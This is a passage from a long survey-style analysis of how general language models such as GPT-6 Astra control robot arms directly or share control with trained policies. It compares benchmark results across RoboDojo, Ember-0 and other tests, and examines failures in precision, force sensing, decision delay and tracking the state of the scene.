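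Knowledge insulation, the method Driess and colleagues propose, lets the VLM change but protects it from the action expert's early mistakes. During training, the system minimises a sum of two errors:

total error = error on words and action tokens + α × error on smooth movements

The number α sets how much the second error counts. The VLM learns from the first error, by predicting text and simplified versions of the robot's movements. The action expert learns from the second error and can read the VLM's internal representations, but its errors change only its own weights. When the robot is running, the action expert produces the movements, because this is much faster than generating them as tokens. The original π0 can update its movements about ten times a second, compared with 1.3 times a second for a version that generates tokens.

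In a table-clearing test, the new policy followed instructions well, while π0 struggled to. The version that outputs tokens also followed instructions well but took twice as long to finish. Protecting the VLM from the action expert therefore appears to help a robot follow instructions.

But the Toyota team found no benefit from the same type of action token, and it made their policies worse at new tasks. They suspect these tokens need much more robot data than they had. As far as their description shows, the action expert's errors still changed the VLM in their policies, so the results do not directly test knowledge insulation.

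### Which pretraining helped

The word "pretraining" often causes confusion in robotics because it can refer to either of two stages. A developer may start from a VLM that learned from images and text, then train it on thousands of hours of robot recordings before teaching it a particular task. The training on images and text and the training on robot recordings are both called pretraining. If the finished policy beats one that had neither, the improvement may come entirely from the robot recordings.

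The Chinese company X Square Robot built its open model WALL-OSS by taking a VLM and training it further on large amounts of robot data. If WALL-OSS learned to clear a table from fewer demonstrations than a policy that started from random weights, the result would not show that knowledge from the web helps robots move, because the earlier robot training could also explain the advantage.

The same problem affects one of the Toyota team's most striking results. They trained the policy that had learned from all their useful data on 200 demonstrations of each of three long tasks, such as packing items into a string bag. It completed 90.2% of the steps on average, by a partial-credit score, and could fit a cap onto a bottle, which the baseline often failed to do. This gain in movement skill may not come from the vision-language data, because the policy had also learned from 1,150 hours of recordings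 of other robots, and the team did not test the two kinds of data separately on these tasks.

Lin, Huang and colleagues come closest to separating them. They measured the effect of robot recordings on a model that was already a VLM, before teaching it the RoboCasa tasks.

| Starting point | RoboCasa tasks only | Other robot recordings first |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 20.3% | Not tested |
| Pretrained VLM | 49.5% | 52.0% |

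Vision-language pretraining added 29 points, while robot recordings added only 2.5, or 4.5 when the team used LoRA. The recordings came second, after vision-language pretraining had already taught the network much of what they could teach, such as how to recognise objects on a table. They might have added much more if they had come first, so the gap is not evidence that images and text matter ten times as much as robot recordings.

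To fill the empty cell, someone would have to train the network from random weights on the robot recordings, then on the RoboCasa tasks, long enough for its performance to level off. If it reached about 50%, vision-language pretraining would mainly be a substitute for robot data. If it stayed near 20%, images and text would be providing something that this amount of robot data could not.

A further version could start from a vision encoder trained on images without any text, to show how much of the benefit depends on language. Scoring choosing the target and moving separately, as in GrinningFace, would also help, as would including tasks with an obvious target but a new movement, such as turning an unfamiliar latch. A policy that used its language training only to understand requests should have no advantage on those tasks. If the VLM-based policy still learned to turn the latch from fewer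 demonstrations than a policy with only image and robot training, that would be good evidence that language had helped it learn to move.

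## How well general language models now control robots directly

The policies in those comparisons all learned movement from robot demonstrations. In direct control, a general language model controls the robot without a learned robot policy. This hardly worked until September 2026. Since then, general models have outperformed specialised policies on several benchmarks, although they still fail at most tasks that need precision.

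### The control loop

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, describe the loop in detail. Their harness connects a language model to a simulated robot with two arms. Each attempt starts with written instructions, which give the goal and some facts about the robot, such as the height of the table and the reach of the arms. The harness and the model then repeat these steps:

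1. The harness sends three camera images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the current position of both grippers.
2. The model reasons about them in text and names a target. A full target has 14 numbers, seven for each arm: three for position, three for rotation and one for how far the gripper is open. The model can give only the numbers it wants to change, and it adds a short note on what it sees and why it is moving.
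3. Ordinary software checks that the arm can reach the target and computes the joint angles along a path to it. If the arm can't reach it, the model gets an error message and the robot stays still.
4. The robot moves.
5. The harness reports how far the gripper ended up from its target and sends new images.

The model has to judge distances from the images, because the harness supplies neither depth measurements nor the positions of objects. The model also has no ready-made skills such as "pick". The harness deletes all but the last two sets of images but keeps all the text, so the model's notes become its main record of what it saw earlier.

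In one episode, the model had to pick up a pair of scissors after the researchers had reversed the signs of the robot's coordinates. It tried to move the gripper toward the hinge, but the next image from the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table. The model wrote that it had confused forward and back, and corrected its course over the next few calls. The robot had no sense of touch, but when the model closed the gripper, it inferred from the position of the fingers that they had stopped against the scissors instead of shutting. It raised the scissors a few millimetres to check its grip, then lifted them clear of the table.

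That episode took 19 calls to the model, so the model chose at most 266 numbers (19 × 14). A robot that takes 50 commands a second needs more numbers than that to move both arms for one second. Direct control is feasible partly because software fills in nearly all of the path.

### Before GPT-6 Astra

Kwon, Di Palo and Johns tested an early version of this approach in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators* (2024). They had GPT-4 write out whole paths for a gripper, without ready-made skills or robot training. GPT-4 needed separate models to find the objects and their outlines, and the tests covered only 30 tasks.

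Two years later, general models were still poor at controlling robots directly. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave several language models control of robot bodies, including a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. Zhang and colleagues report that on 40 simulated tabletop tasks from LIBERO, the models completed more and more of the intermediate steps but finished between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks.

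General models were more useful working with another model than controlling the robot alone. 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a vision-language-action model proposed each movement and a general model accepted, changed or replaced it. This considerably improved results on the same LIBERO tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom belong to the RoboDojo team, tested three general models on all 42 of the benchmark's simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.5 each made 50 attempts per task, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-Flash made 10. The researchers compared the results with the published scores of 40 specialised policies.

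Astra succeeded in 472 attempts (22.48%) and ranked above all 40 policies. The best policy, DM0.5, scored 19.34%, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored 6.91%. The other two general models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, scored 0.88% and 1.92%. All three used the same harness, so the harness can't explain why Astra did so much better than the other two. Williams reports that Astra held first place only briefly.

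The overall score is the average of five categories, and Astra's results varied widely between them. GalaxeaVLA, the third-ranked system, is included because it did best of the three at precision and long tasks.

| Success rate (simulated) | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (12 tasks, half the attempts in randomised scenes) | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Precision (8 tasks) | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
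| Long tasks (8) | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory (6 tasks) | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Open-ended instructions (8 tasks) | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |

Astra ranks first only because of the open-ended tasks, where the robot has to work out what to do from words or a picture. Without them, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%.

The comparison also slightly favours the general models, because they received a description of each task and of how the benchmark scores it, while the specialised policies received only the usual instruction. It is unclear how much use the specialised policies could have made of more text.

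Some of the individual tasks show the contrast better than the averages do.

| Task (simulated) | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Align blocks | 50% | 0% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Fill a pen holder | 0% | 22% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0% | 58.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |
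| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0% | 90% |

Astra can surely play tic-tac-toe, and it chose the right tile in at least one mahjong episode, but it never completed either task in 50 attempts. As with the chess robot in Moravec's paradox, knowing the game was not enough to complete the physical task. Astra also failed all 50 attempts at filling a pen holder.

Astra also did better than specialised policies on some tasks that depend on skilled movement. It was far better than any specialised policy at pushing a T-shaped block into place, which requires continual physical correction. It also earned 76% of the available partial credit for folding clothes, compared with 57.5% for the best of the four leading policies. Almost every system failed to plug in a charger. Astra scored zero, and none of those four policies got more than 4%, even with partial credit.

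### Does a description of the movement help?

Zhang and colleagues also gave Astra an example of how to do each task. They chose 34 tasks and ten layouts of each, and showed the model one successful attempt from a different layout. In one version, the model saw camera images with the gripper's position at each point. In the other, it read a prose description of the same movement.

| What Astra received | Successes out of 340 |
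|---|---|
| No example | 78 (22.9%) |
| Images and gripper positions | 61 (17.9%) |
| Description in words | 44 (12.9%) |

Astra did worse with the description. It turned 18 failures into successes and 52 successes into failures, which is too large a difference to be chance. The images turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures, which could be chance. Perhaps Astra copied positions that were right in the example but wrong in the new scene. It may also have already interpreted most of the tasks correctly, so an example could not add much.

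This is evidence that a correct description of a movement doesn't always help, even when the model can move the robot. But the evidence covers only one example per task. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra did much better on a humanoid benchmark after studying demonstrations and writing its own notes and code. Working out what several examples have in common may be more useful than reading about one.

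### Correcting mistakes

Astra's success depends heavily on seeing when a movement has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight layouts of a simple pickup task that Astra could already do. It succeeded in all eight when they turned the camera images upside down, in six when they mirrored the images left to right, and in three when they added a random error averaging 10 centimetres to every movement.

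Eight attempts are too few to rank these conditions, and the researchers did not run the same test on any specialised policy. But the attempts do show that Astra isn't just repeating a memorised sequence of positions.

Correcting mistakes one call at a time is too slow for some tasks. Astra can avoid the delay by writing a program in advance, which researchers tested with two simulated robot hands at a piano. The program issued 45 joint commands every twentieth of a second. After 33 attempts, it played a two-handed "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" with a score of 0.90 out of 1, about the same as a reference policy trained by reinforcement learning (0.89). Astra reached only 0.60 on a Chopin excerpt after 150 attempts. The "Twinkle" program also scored 0.90 on a C major scale it hadn't been developed on, but only 0.56 on a D major scale, so much of it was specific to certain keys. Astra chose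 the movements before the performance and improved them through practice, so this isn't direct control in the sense used here.

### On real arms in September

The same team tried to run RoboDojo's tests on physical robots but had to stop because Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements. Some of them damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. The researchers kept 33 trials from 12 tasks, in which Astra succeeded once, at stacking bowls. On the full set of 18 real tasks, the best specialised policy they list succeeded in 24.4% of trials. We can't estimate Astra's true success rate from only the trials that were kept, but they are a good reason not to assume that its simulated scores carry over to physical robots.

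Most people saw a much more flattering result in a widely shared video, in which an OpenAI employee had Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Williams notes that the impressive version was the fifth attempt.

Robocurve's test is more informative because it also reports failures. The company builds open-source tools for testing robots, according to its Y Combinator profile. Menon, Machcha and colleagues published Robocurve's results on September 4, the day after Astra's release. They used two real YAM arms and a harness that worked much like the simulated one, with three camera views.

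According to 机器之心, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 8 of 20. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 trials. It usually found the piece, gripped it by the knob and carried it close to the slot, but couldn't get it in.

With 20 trials per task, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are about 76 to 99% for the block and 3 to 30% for the puzzle piece, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The block can be several centimetres off and still land in the bowl, but the puzzle piece has to be placed more precisely to fit its slot. If the trials had been scored with partial credit, Astra would have looked fairly competent at the puzzle too.

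### How much the harness matters

In October, NVIDIA researchers tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks (Yang, Khetan and Zhang, *Astranomy*, 2026). 未尽研究 reports that Astra succeeded in 66.3% of trials when it controlled the robot directly, and in 74.8% when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave it tools and a continuous record of its work. Both rates were higher than those of the specialised policies on the same benchmark. With Codex, vague instructions worked nearly as well as standard ones.

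The press account doesn't report the number of trials. If each setup made one attempt per task, the 8.5-point gain from Codex could easily be luck, but with ten attempts per task it would almost certainly be real.

The 66.3% and the 22.48% from RoboDojo come from the same model, Astra, on different tasks, so the higher figure doesn't show that Astra improved. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, has said that putting Astra into his team's framework raised its benchmark results to about 99% overnight. It is hard to judge Astra from that figure without knowing what the tasks were and how much the framework contributed.

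RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark, tested some parts of a harness one at a time. It ran four general models through the same control software, Agent2Act. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* gives Claude Opus 5.5 an overall score of 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, effectively a tie. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored lower. All four beat the specialised policies at following instructions and judging space, but one of those policies, Paimon, did better than the general models at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

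When the testers stopped reporting how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The average number of decisions per attempt rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time from 32.5 to 58 minutes. Astra placed a block in a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier moves, but in only two without one. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempt to place it. Four layouts are very few, but such repetition is expected when a model has no record of what it has just tried.

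In another trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. A general model almost certainly contains the information that pots have handles for lifting, so this one probably failed to use it. The short instruction helped, whereas a full description of a movement had made Astra perform worse on RoboDojo. One possible reason is that "hold the handles" applies wherever the pot is.

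### The November results

The best evidence from real robots is Ember-0, a benchmark run by XDOF, a robot infrastructure company. It has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, including tool use, handling cloth and finding hidden objects. XDOF runs each task 30 times per model, for a total of 480 trials, on six sets of YAM arms. People mark the completed steps, missed grasps and collisions. The model receives images from cameras above the arms and on the wrists, and the robot has no touch sensors.

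量子位 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Each model ran 480 trials, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The new model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. No model had unfolded the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

The largest gain was in picking up bread with tongs, where success rose from 10% to 90%. Since each task counts for one sixteenth of the score, this one accounts for 5 of the 21.6 points. The rest came from many other tasks, such as moving a potato crisp without crushing it, tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, and pulling on a towel to bring a distant toy within reach.

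GPT-6.2 Astra was also somewhat faster. Its average delay before each batch of movements was 10.1 seconds, down from 15. The arms can't adjust to anything during this delay. Within a day of its first trials, the model led a ranking of models on the SO-101, a real arm that costs about $150.

Other organisations have begun similar tests. In October, Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics v0.1, which uses physical arms in its own lab. Its simulated humanoid test followed a month later. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. On November 23, language models held the top two places on that index, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Playground credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with the recent acceleration.

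Playground also found that precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, improved sharply over the next three months. The leading system's odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 21-fold. A rise of that size could mean going from 2% to 30% success, so it does not show that robots have become reliable at these tasks. Playground still counts most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

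### What this means for the three views

Ember-0 changed the model but kept the same arms and sensors, so it comes close to directly testing Brooks's prediction that a better model will help little where force and touch matter. Handling tongs and potato crisps seems to depend on both, and GPT-6.2 Astra improved at these tasks without touch sensors. This counts against the strongest form of his argument. A milder form is still consistent with these results, because a model that watches closely can manage without touch when it has time and the object tolerates some error, but the puzzle piece and the charger tolerate very little.

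Results from the RoboDojo simulator complicate Brooks's claim that touch is what's missing. The specialised policy DM0.5 inserted tubes in 59% of trials, and Astra in none. If specialised policies can learn the task in that simulator, Astra probably lacked something there that robot training can supply. This fits the claim that words leave out part of the skill better than it fits Brooks's claim.

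There is still good evidence for the planner view that another system should often do the moving, even though language models can do it themselves. Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) had Astra share control with the policy π0.5 on part of RoboDojo. Astra corrected the target or brought the gripper into position, and then π0.5 took over. Together they succeeded in 48% of trials. Over 50 trials each, shared control used about 625 million tokens, compared with 1.13 billion for direct control. With a simulated robot hand, shared control succeeded in five of ten trials, while Astra alone struggled to coordinate the fingers.

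Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes a system that divided the work more strictly between models. Astra chose the steps, π0.5 carried them out, and a small third model checked whether each step was finished. On RoboMME, a benchmark of tasks that require memory, the system succeeded in 79% of episodes, about 35 percentage points above the best published system that had no privileged information. It needed only 3.6 calls to Astra per episode. Memory tasks suit a planner, so this result may not carry over to tasks where the grasp is the hard part.

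The view that general training can produce movement has gained the most support. Without a learned policy, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% and Astra 22.48% on the same tasks with the same harness, and Astra's successor then doubled Astra's score on real arms. Claude models also show the ability, so it isn't unique to OpenAI. As *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) points out, the early studies of Astra each emphasise particular benchmarks or settings, and a model that leads several rankings but fails most real tasks is still far from a general robot controller.

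These results also count against the simple idea that knowing how to describe a task is enough to do it. Astra succeeded in 42 of 50 attempts to pick up a named object on RoboDojo, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 10. GPT-5.5 could presumably explain how to pick up a pair of scissors about as well as Astra could, so the gap probably wasn't due to a difference in their ability to explain the task.

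## Which physical tasks still fail, and why

GPT-6 Astra still fails at some tasks that it can describe well. Sometimes its cameras can't see where two parts meet, and sometimes it detects the problem but responds too late. A failure caused by a missing sensor doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. The tests below all used GPT-6 Astra, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has already overcome some similar difficulties.

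### Simulated pens and real plugs

In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a team led by the Chinese company SenseTime found a wide gap between Astra's simulated and real results. Astra succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on two sets of simulated tasks, SIMPLE and the LIBERO family. It had studied demonstrations beforehand and could take up to ten times the standard number of steps.

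Those conditions also helped Astra fill a pen holder in simulation. It had failed this RoboDojo task in all 50 standard attempts but now succeeded in all five. Each attempt took an average of 4 hours and 23 minutes and used 55 million tokens, or about $55 by the team's rule of thumb. In both reported trials on a real two-armed robot, Astra put pens into a holder in 11 to 14 minutes without demonstrations. The team presented those trials as examples of what Astra can do, so they don't show that the real task is easier than the simulated one.

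Across eight real robots, Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It failed all 11 attempts to put a plug into a socket. With so few attempts, its true success rate on the plug task could be as high as 28%.

The plug trials used three different arms, and the problems differed:

- On the first arm, a failed insertion typically drove the plug into the socket, and the collision triggered a protective stop.
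- On the second, Astra gripped the plug without checking whether that grip would allow an insertion. In one trial, it noticed after many small pushes that the plug was barely moving, pulled back 2.2 millimetres and reported that it could not confirm the result.
- On the third, the cameras could barely see the pins and the socket, and the arm could not reach positions that would have given a better view.

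### Where knowledge stops becoming movement

The SenseTime-led team also compared versions of the harness on RoboDojo to see which worked best. Some included π0.5, a robot policy that succeeded in only 6.9% of attempts by itself, even after training on RoboDojo's tasks.

| What Astra does (simulated) | Success rate | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sets joint angles | 9.7% | 1.1 million |
| Sets one gripper target at a time | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
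| Sets one to four gripper targets, as it chooses | 20.0% | 1.1 million |
| Names subgoals for π0.5 to carry out | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
| Reviews π0.5's proposed moves, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
| Studies demonstrations, then sets gripper targets | 29.7% | 9.6 million |
| Studies demonstrations and reviews π0.5's moves | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

Most versions had 126 attempts, so the six-point gap between joint angles and gripper targets could be luck. The difference was much clearer on BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of long household activities, where Astra completed 1 of 100 tasks when it set joint angles and 37 when it set gripper positions and rotations. Astra seems able to work out roughly where a hand should go, but not what each joint must do to get it there, which ordinary software can calculate.

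When Astra only named the next subgoal for π0.5, the pair did no better than π0.5 alone. When Astra saw each movement π0.5 proposed and could accept, change or reject it, success rose to 25.8%. Limiting Astra to naming subgoals would therefore have wasted most of what it could contribute here. This second version also did ten points better than Astra alone, which suggests that Astra can recognise a good movement more reliably than it can produce one, although luck could explain part of the difference.

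Combining demonstrations with π0.5 raised the success rate on precision tasks, such as inserting tubes and keys, to 46%, from 15% with demonstrations alone. More than half of the precision attempts still failed, and each attempt cost about $19.

Written instructions can help too. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Astra attempted five difficult tabletop tasks ten times each, with different kinds of example. It succeeded in 64% of trials with no example, 64% with video frames and 78% with a written description of the steps. The success rate was 82% with the written steps and a recording of the arm's movements, and 86% with all three kinds of example.

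The 14-point gain from the description could be chance, but it contrasts with the earlier RoboDojo experiment, where a description made Astra worse. The description may have helped here because it told Astra things it had missed, such as which of two bowls to take. Recorded movements helped with a different problem. Astra kept trying to lower the gripper onto a mug even though a microwave door was in the way. After it received a recorded movement, it turned the arm and approached from another angle.

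The same researchers built 36 simulated scenes with simple goals that required awkward movements, such as carrying a long bar through a narrow opening. Astra completed 4 without examples and 18 with examples. It could presumably have described how the bar must turn before it goes through, but it had more trouble turning the bar and moving it forward at the same time.

### What trained policies and controllers add

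A trained policy helps most with tasks like those it trained on. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the robot company Galbot compared Astra alone, π0.5 alone and the two together under shared control. On ten RoboDojo tasks, shared control succeeded in 48% of attempts and Astra alone in 26%. π0.5 supplied 86% of the movement steps under shared control. On ten easier tasks from RoboLab, for which π0.5 had no specific training, Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts and shared control in 46.

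RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, shows the pattern within one set of tasks. Each entry is the number of successes in 25 attempts.

| Kind of task (simulated) | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, in π0.5's training | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Multi-step, in π0.5's training | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Multi-step, not in π0.5's training | 1 | 14 | 9 |

Astra's advantage over π0.5 on the unfamiliar tasks is too large to be luck. Its lead over shared control there may not be.

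Turning an object within the hand is one of Astra's clearest weaknesses. Some fingers have to let go and move while the others keep the object from falling. Galbot compared Astra with policies that had learned each task by reinforcement learning. Astra and the trained policy both kept hold of a block in all five runs, but the trained policy matched the target rotation in 63.5% of time steps and Astra in 4.4%. With a cylinder, the figures were 76.9% and 0.5%.

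Astra rarely shifted its fingers, and the safe grip it kept prevented the rotation. Slow thinking cannot explain the failure, because the clock ran only while the hand moved. The comparison with the trained policies isn't perfectly fair, since they had different sensor data and could react at every step.

Even a simple grasp can fail when the robot's hand has many joints. The SenseTime-led team had Astra write its own code for grasping a toy on a real robot with two such hands, and it failed in all three hour-long attempts. With grasp scripts written by a person, it succeeded in all three attempts, in 9 to 26 minutes. A person could therefore write down the knowledge Astra lacked, which counts against the view that such skill can never be put into words. However, a script of hand movements is much more exact than the instructions people normally give each other.

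With humanoids, too, Astra did much better when trained controllers handled balance and coordination and it only had to choose speeds, directions or a few target points. In one of Galbot's tests, it had to describe the motion of the humanoid's whole body, which took 1,625 numbers for each half second. It failed to reach the end of a simulated obstacle course in five attempts, while a learned motion planner got there in 13 seconds. With the trained controllers, Astra beat the best of three published methods on 13 of 30 tasks in HumanoidBench and succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts on SIMPLE. In HumanoidBench, it also received exact information about the simulated scene, which a real robot would not have.

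### More contact, fewer successes

*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested which physical demands Astra cannot handle, using 16 household tasks on a real two-armed robot and in a simulated copy of the same workspace. The researchers measured and weighed the real objects and adjusted the simulated friction until the simulated objects slid much like the real ones. Astra had three trials per task in each setting and no demonstrations.

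| What the task requires | Examples | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable grasp and good alignment | Nesting cups, hanging up a hat | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Also controlling force | Uncapping a marker, lifting jelly | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Also changing contacts partway through | Unscrewing a bottle cap, sweeping up scattered blocks | 0% | 0% |

The number of successes was the same in both settings for ten tasks and differed by one for the other six. Simulator errors are therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, at least for this model and these tasks.

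The levels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Astra failed all six attempts to hang up a hat, which needs no special control of force, because it couldn't line up the hat's opening with the rack. It succeeded in all six attempts to pour marbles, a second-level task. The objects' starting positions also matter. In one trial, Astra swept up two blocks that lay near the dustpan, but it couldn't collect three scattered ones because it had to reposition the brush for each sweep.

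An easier task, lining up a charger with a socket without inserting it, helps explain the plug failures. Astra succeeded in all three real trials, which people judged by eye, and in two of three simulator trials, which used a fixed tolerance. A plug that looks aligned may still be a millimetre or two off, and pushing it in then requires a correction that alignment alone doesn't.

### Not seeing precisely

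Success can depend on where the camera is. In a trial by the SenseTime-led team, Astra tried to put a flower in a vase using a single arm. The arm held the flower from above, so the camera on its wrist could not see the mouth of the vase, and Astra dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera could see into the vase, and then inserted the flower.

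Trained policies have had little chance to learn to move a robot's camera for a better view, because people who record demonstrations can usually see the scene for themselves and rarely do this. Astra found the solution without a demonstration, and better reasoning should make such solutions more common on robots with a movable camera.

Judging distance is a separate problem. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* reports Astra's results on four simulated tasks with different information about depth. Astra succeeded in 47.5% of trials with ordinary images, 60% when it was also given the cameras' positions and optical settings, and 67.5% with an exact depth map. When it had to estimate distances itself, its average errors in three examples were between 1.9 and 3.8 centimetres, which is far too large for inserting a plug.

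The size of the improvement is uncertain because each version had only 40 trials. Nearly a third of trials failed even with perfect depth information, so poor vision is only part of the problem. A model can reduce its errors by moving a little and looking again, but a depth camera may be a simpler fix.

### Not sensing force

Jelly is difficult because the robot has to squeeze hard enough to lift it without breaking it. Astra failed in all six of Yu and colleagues' jelly trials. In examples from both settings, it closed the gripper on the jelly, but the jelly stayed where it was. The real arms had no contact-force sensors. In the simulator, Astra could set the distance between the fingers, but not how hard they pressed.

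*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* provides the best evidence that a missing measurement causes some failures, based on five simulated tasks with 20 trials each.

| What Astra received (simulated) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Touch readings only | 16% |
| Camera images and touch images | 30% |
| Camera images and forces written as text | 50% |
| Camera images, touch images and text | 48% |

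Adding the text, which gave the force along each of three axes, more than tripled the success rate with the same model and tasks. In one trial that also included touch images, Astra was inserting an HDMI plug when the vertical force rose. It inferred that something was blocking the plug, corrected the position and continued once the force had fallen.

This supports Brooks's argument that dexterity depends on touch. But it weakens his further claim that a machine would have to learn from recordings of touch, since Astra could use the readings without additional training. Its earlier training apparently covered contact well enough for it to interpret a measured force. Half of the trials still failed, and sensors on a real robot would probably give less accurate readings than simulated ones.

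Better reasoning can sometimes make up for a missing sensor. GPT-6.2 Astra, controlling a real wheeled robot, had to press a button on a washing machine. It moved forward in small steps and watched for a change in joint effort to detect when the finger made contact. It pressed the button in both trials, although the wash cycle didn't start in either. Astra's gains with tongs and potato crisps also came without touch sensors. But a robot that gets no sign of how hard it is pressing will still have to guess.

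### Thinking too slowly

The clearest example of decision delay comes from the SenseTime-led team's simulated apartment, where time keeps passing while the model thinks. Astra was watching an egg fry and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg was charred.

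Most simulators don't count thinking time, so their results don't show this problem. RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but Astra computed for an average of 55 minutes per attempt. On a real humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run thinking, and one attempt to pick up a toy and drop it somewhere else took more than an hour.

The delay is even more obvious in walking. In the last of Galbot's five obstacle-course attempts, Astra needed 250 calls for 30 seconds of motion. The calls averaged 39.86 seconds each, which adds up to about 2 hours and 46 minutes of waiting. The learned planner needed about 0.08 seconds per call, making it roughly 500 times faster.

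A model that reasons better could plan around its own slowness. For example, Astra could have turned the burner off before the egg was ready and let the remaining heat finish cooking it. Planning ahead would not help with surprises, such as a pen that starts to slip. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's average delay on Ember-0 is more than 100 times the time human fingers take to respond to a slip. For the foreseeable future, something other than a large general model will probably have to react to slips.

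### Losing track of the scene

In the same simulated apartment, Astra opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, then began carrying fruit to the table. The door stayed open for nearly eight minutes. In a RoboDojo test, Astra put away a laptop and hung headphones on a stand, then went back to adjust one earcup. The adjustment pulled the headphones off the stand, and Astra didn't rehang them before the attempt ended.

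Astra also misjudges whether it has finished. When it tried to hang up a mug, it saw the handle overlap the peg in the camera image and concluded that the mug was hanging, without checking that the peg had gone through the handle. The mug ended up on the table.

Better reasoning could help most with this kind of failure. Astra surely knows that a refrigerator door should not stay open, and it could see the door, so a missing sensor or slow motor doesn't explain the failure. It didn't use what it knew while it was doing something else, much as Ryle's chess player could recite a maxim without seeing that it applied to the position.

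Changes to the harness may already help. When the SenseTime-led team added a second model to check the result of each action, success on RoboDojo rose from 15.6% to 24.7%. When they instead replaced most of the history with a short summary, it rose from 15.6% to 21.1%. Either gain could be partly luck, since each version had only 126 attempts. The summary is still attractive because Astra used only a third as many tokens with it.

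### Hardware limits

Robots also overheat, jam and reach their joint limits. The fingers of the robot with many-jointed hands stalled during repeated attempts to grasp an object and reached 62 °C, the limit Astra had set for itself. Another robot's torso overheated and ended both attempts to collect four flowers in a basket. Astra had placed only one flower across the two attempts.

Protective stops cause further failures that a simulator would not record. If a gripper touches the table while folding thin cloth, the whole arm can halt, and Astra cannot restart it. Better control of cloth would avoid some of these stops. GPT-6.2 Astra has since unfolded a T-shirt on real arms.

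A robot's shape affects which skills a task requires. Yu and colleagues point out that their grippers couldn't turn far enough to unscrew a bottle cap in one motion, so Astra had to release the cap and grip it again several times. A gripper that could keep turning would remove the need to regrip without any change to the model.

A model can also fail by not planning for the limits of its body. In a real test in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Astra had to put a block into a closely fitting cup. It sometimes picked up the block properly but then turned its wrist as far as the joint allowed, which left no room for the final movement. It succeeded in two of five trials, and in four of five after seeing one demonstration of a similar task. Five trials are too few to measure the gain, but the arm was capable of the movement and the mistake was in the planning.

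Slow models probably make the hardware problems worse. A robot that holds its arms up for an hour while the model runs has much longer to overheat than one that finishes in a few minutes. Some failures that look like mechanical faults might therefore disappear if the same model ran faster on the same robot.

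## Whether the new ability comes from text or from other training

GPT-6 Astra moves robots far better than GPT-5.5 did, although it is probably not much better at describing the tasks. At least five things could have contributed to the improvement:

- Text contains a great deal about how objects behave, and a newer model may be better at applying it to what the cameras show.
- Writing code requires a model to turn a goal into exact values, run the result and correct its mistakes, much as direct control does.
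- Better spatial vision would let a model judge distances and angles more accurately.
- The laboratories may have trained their models on robot data.
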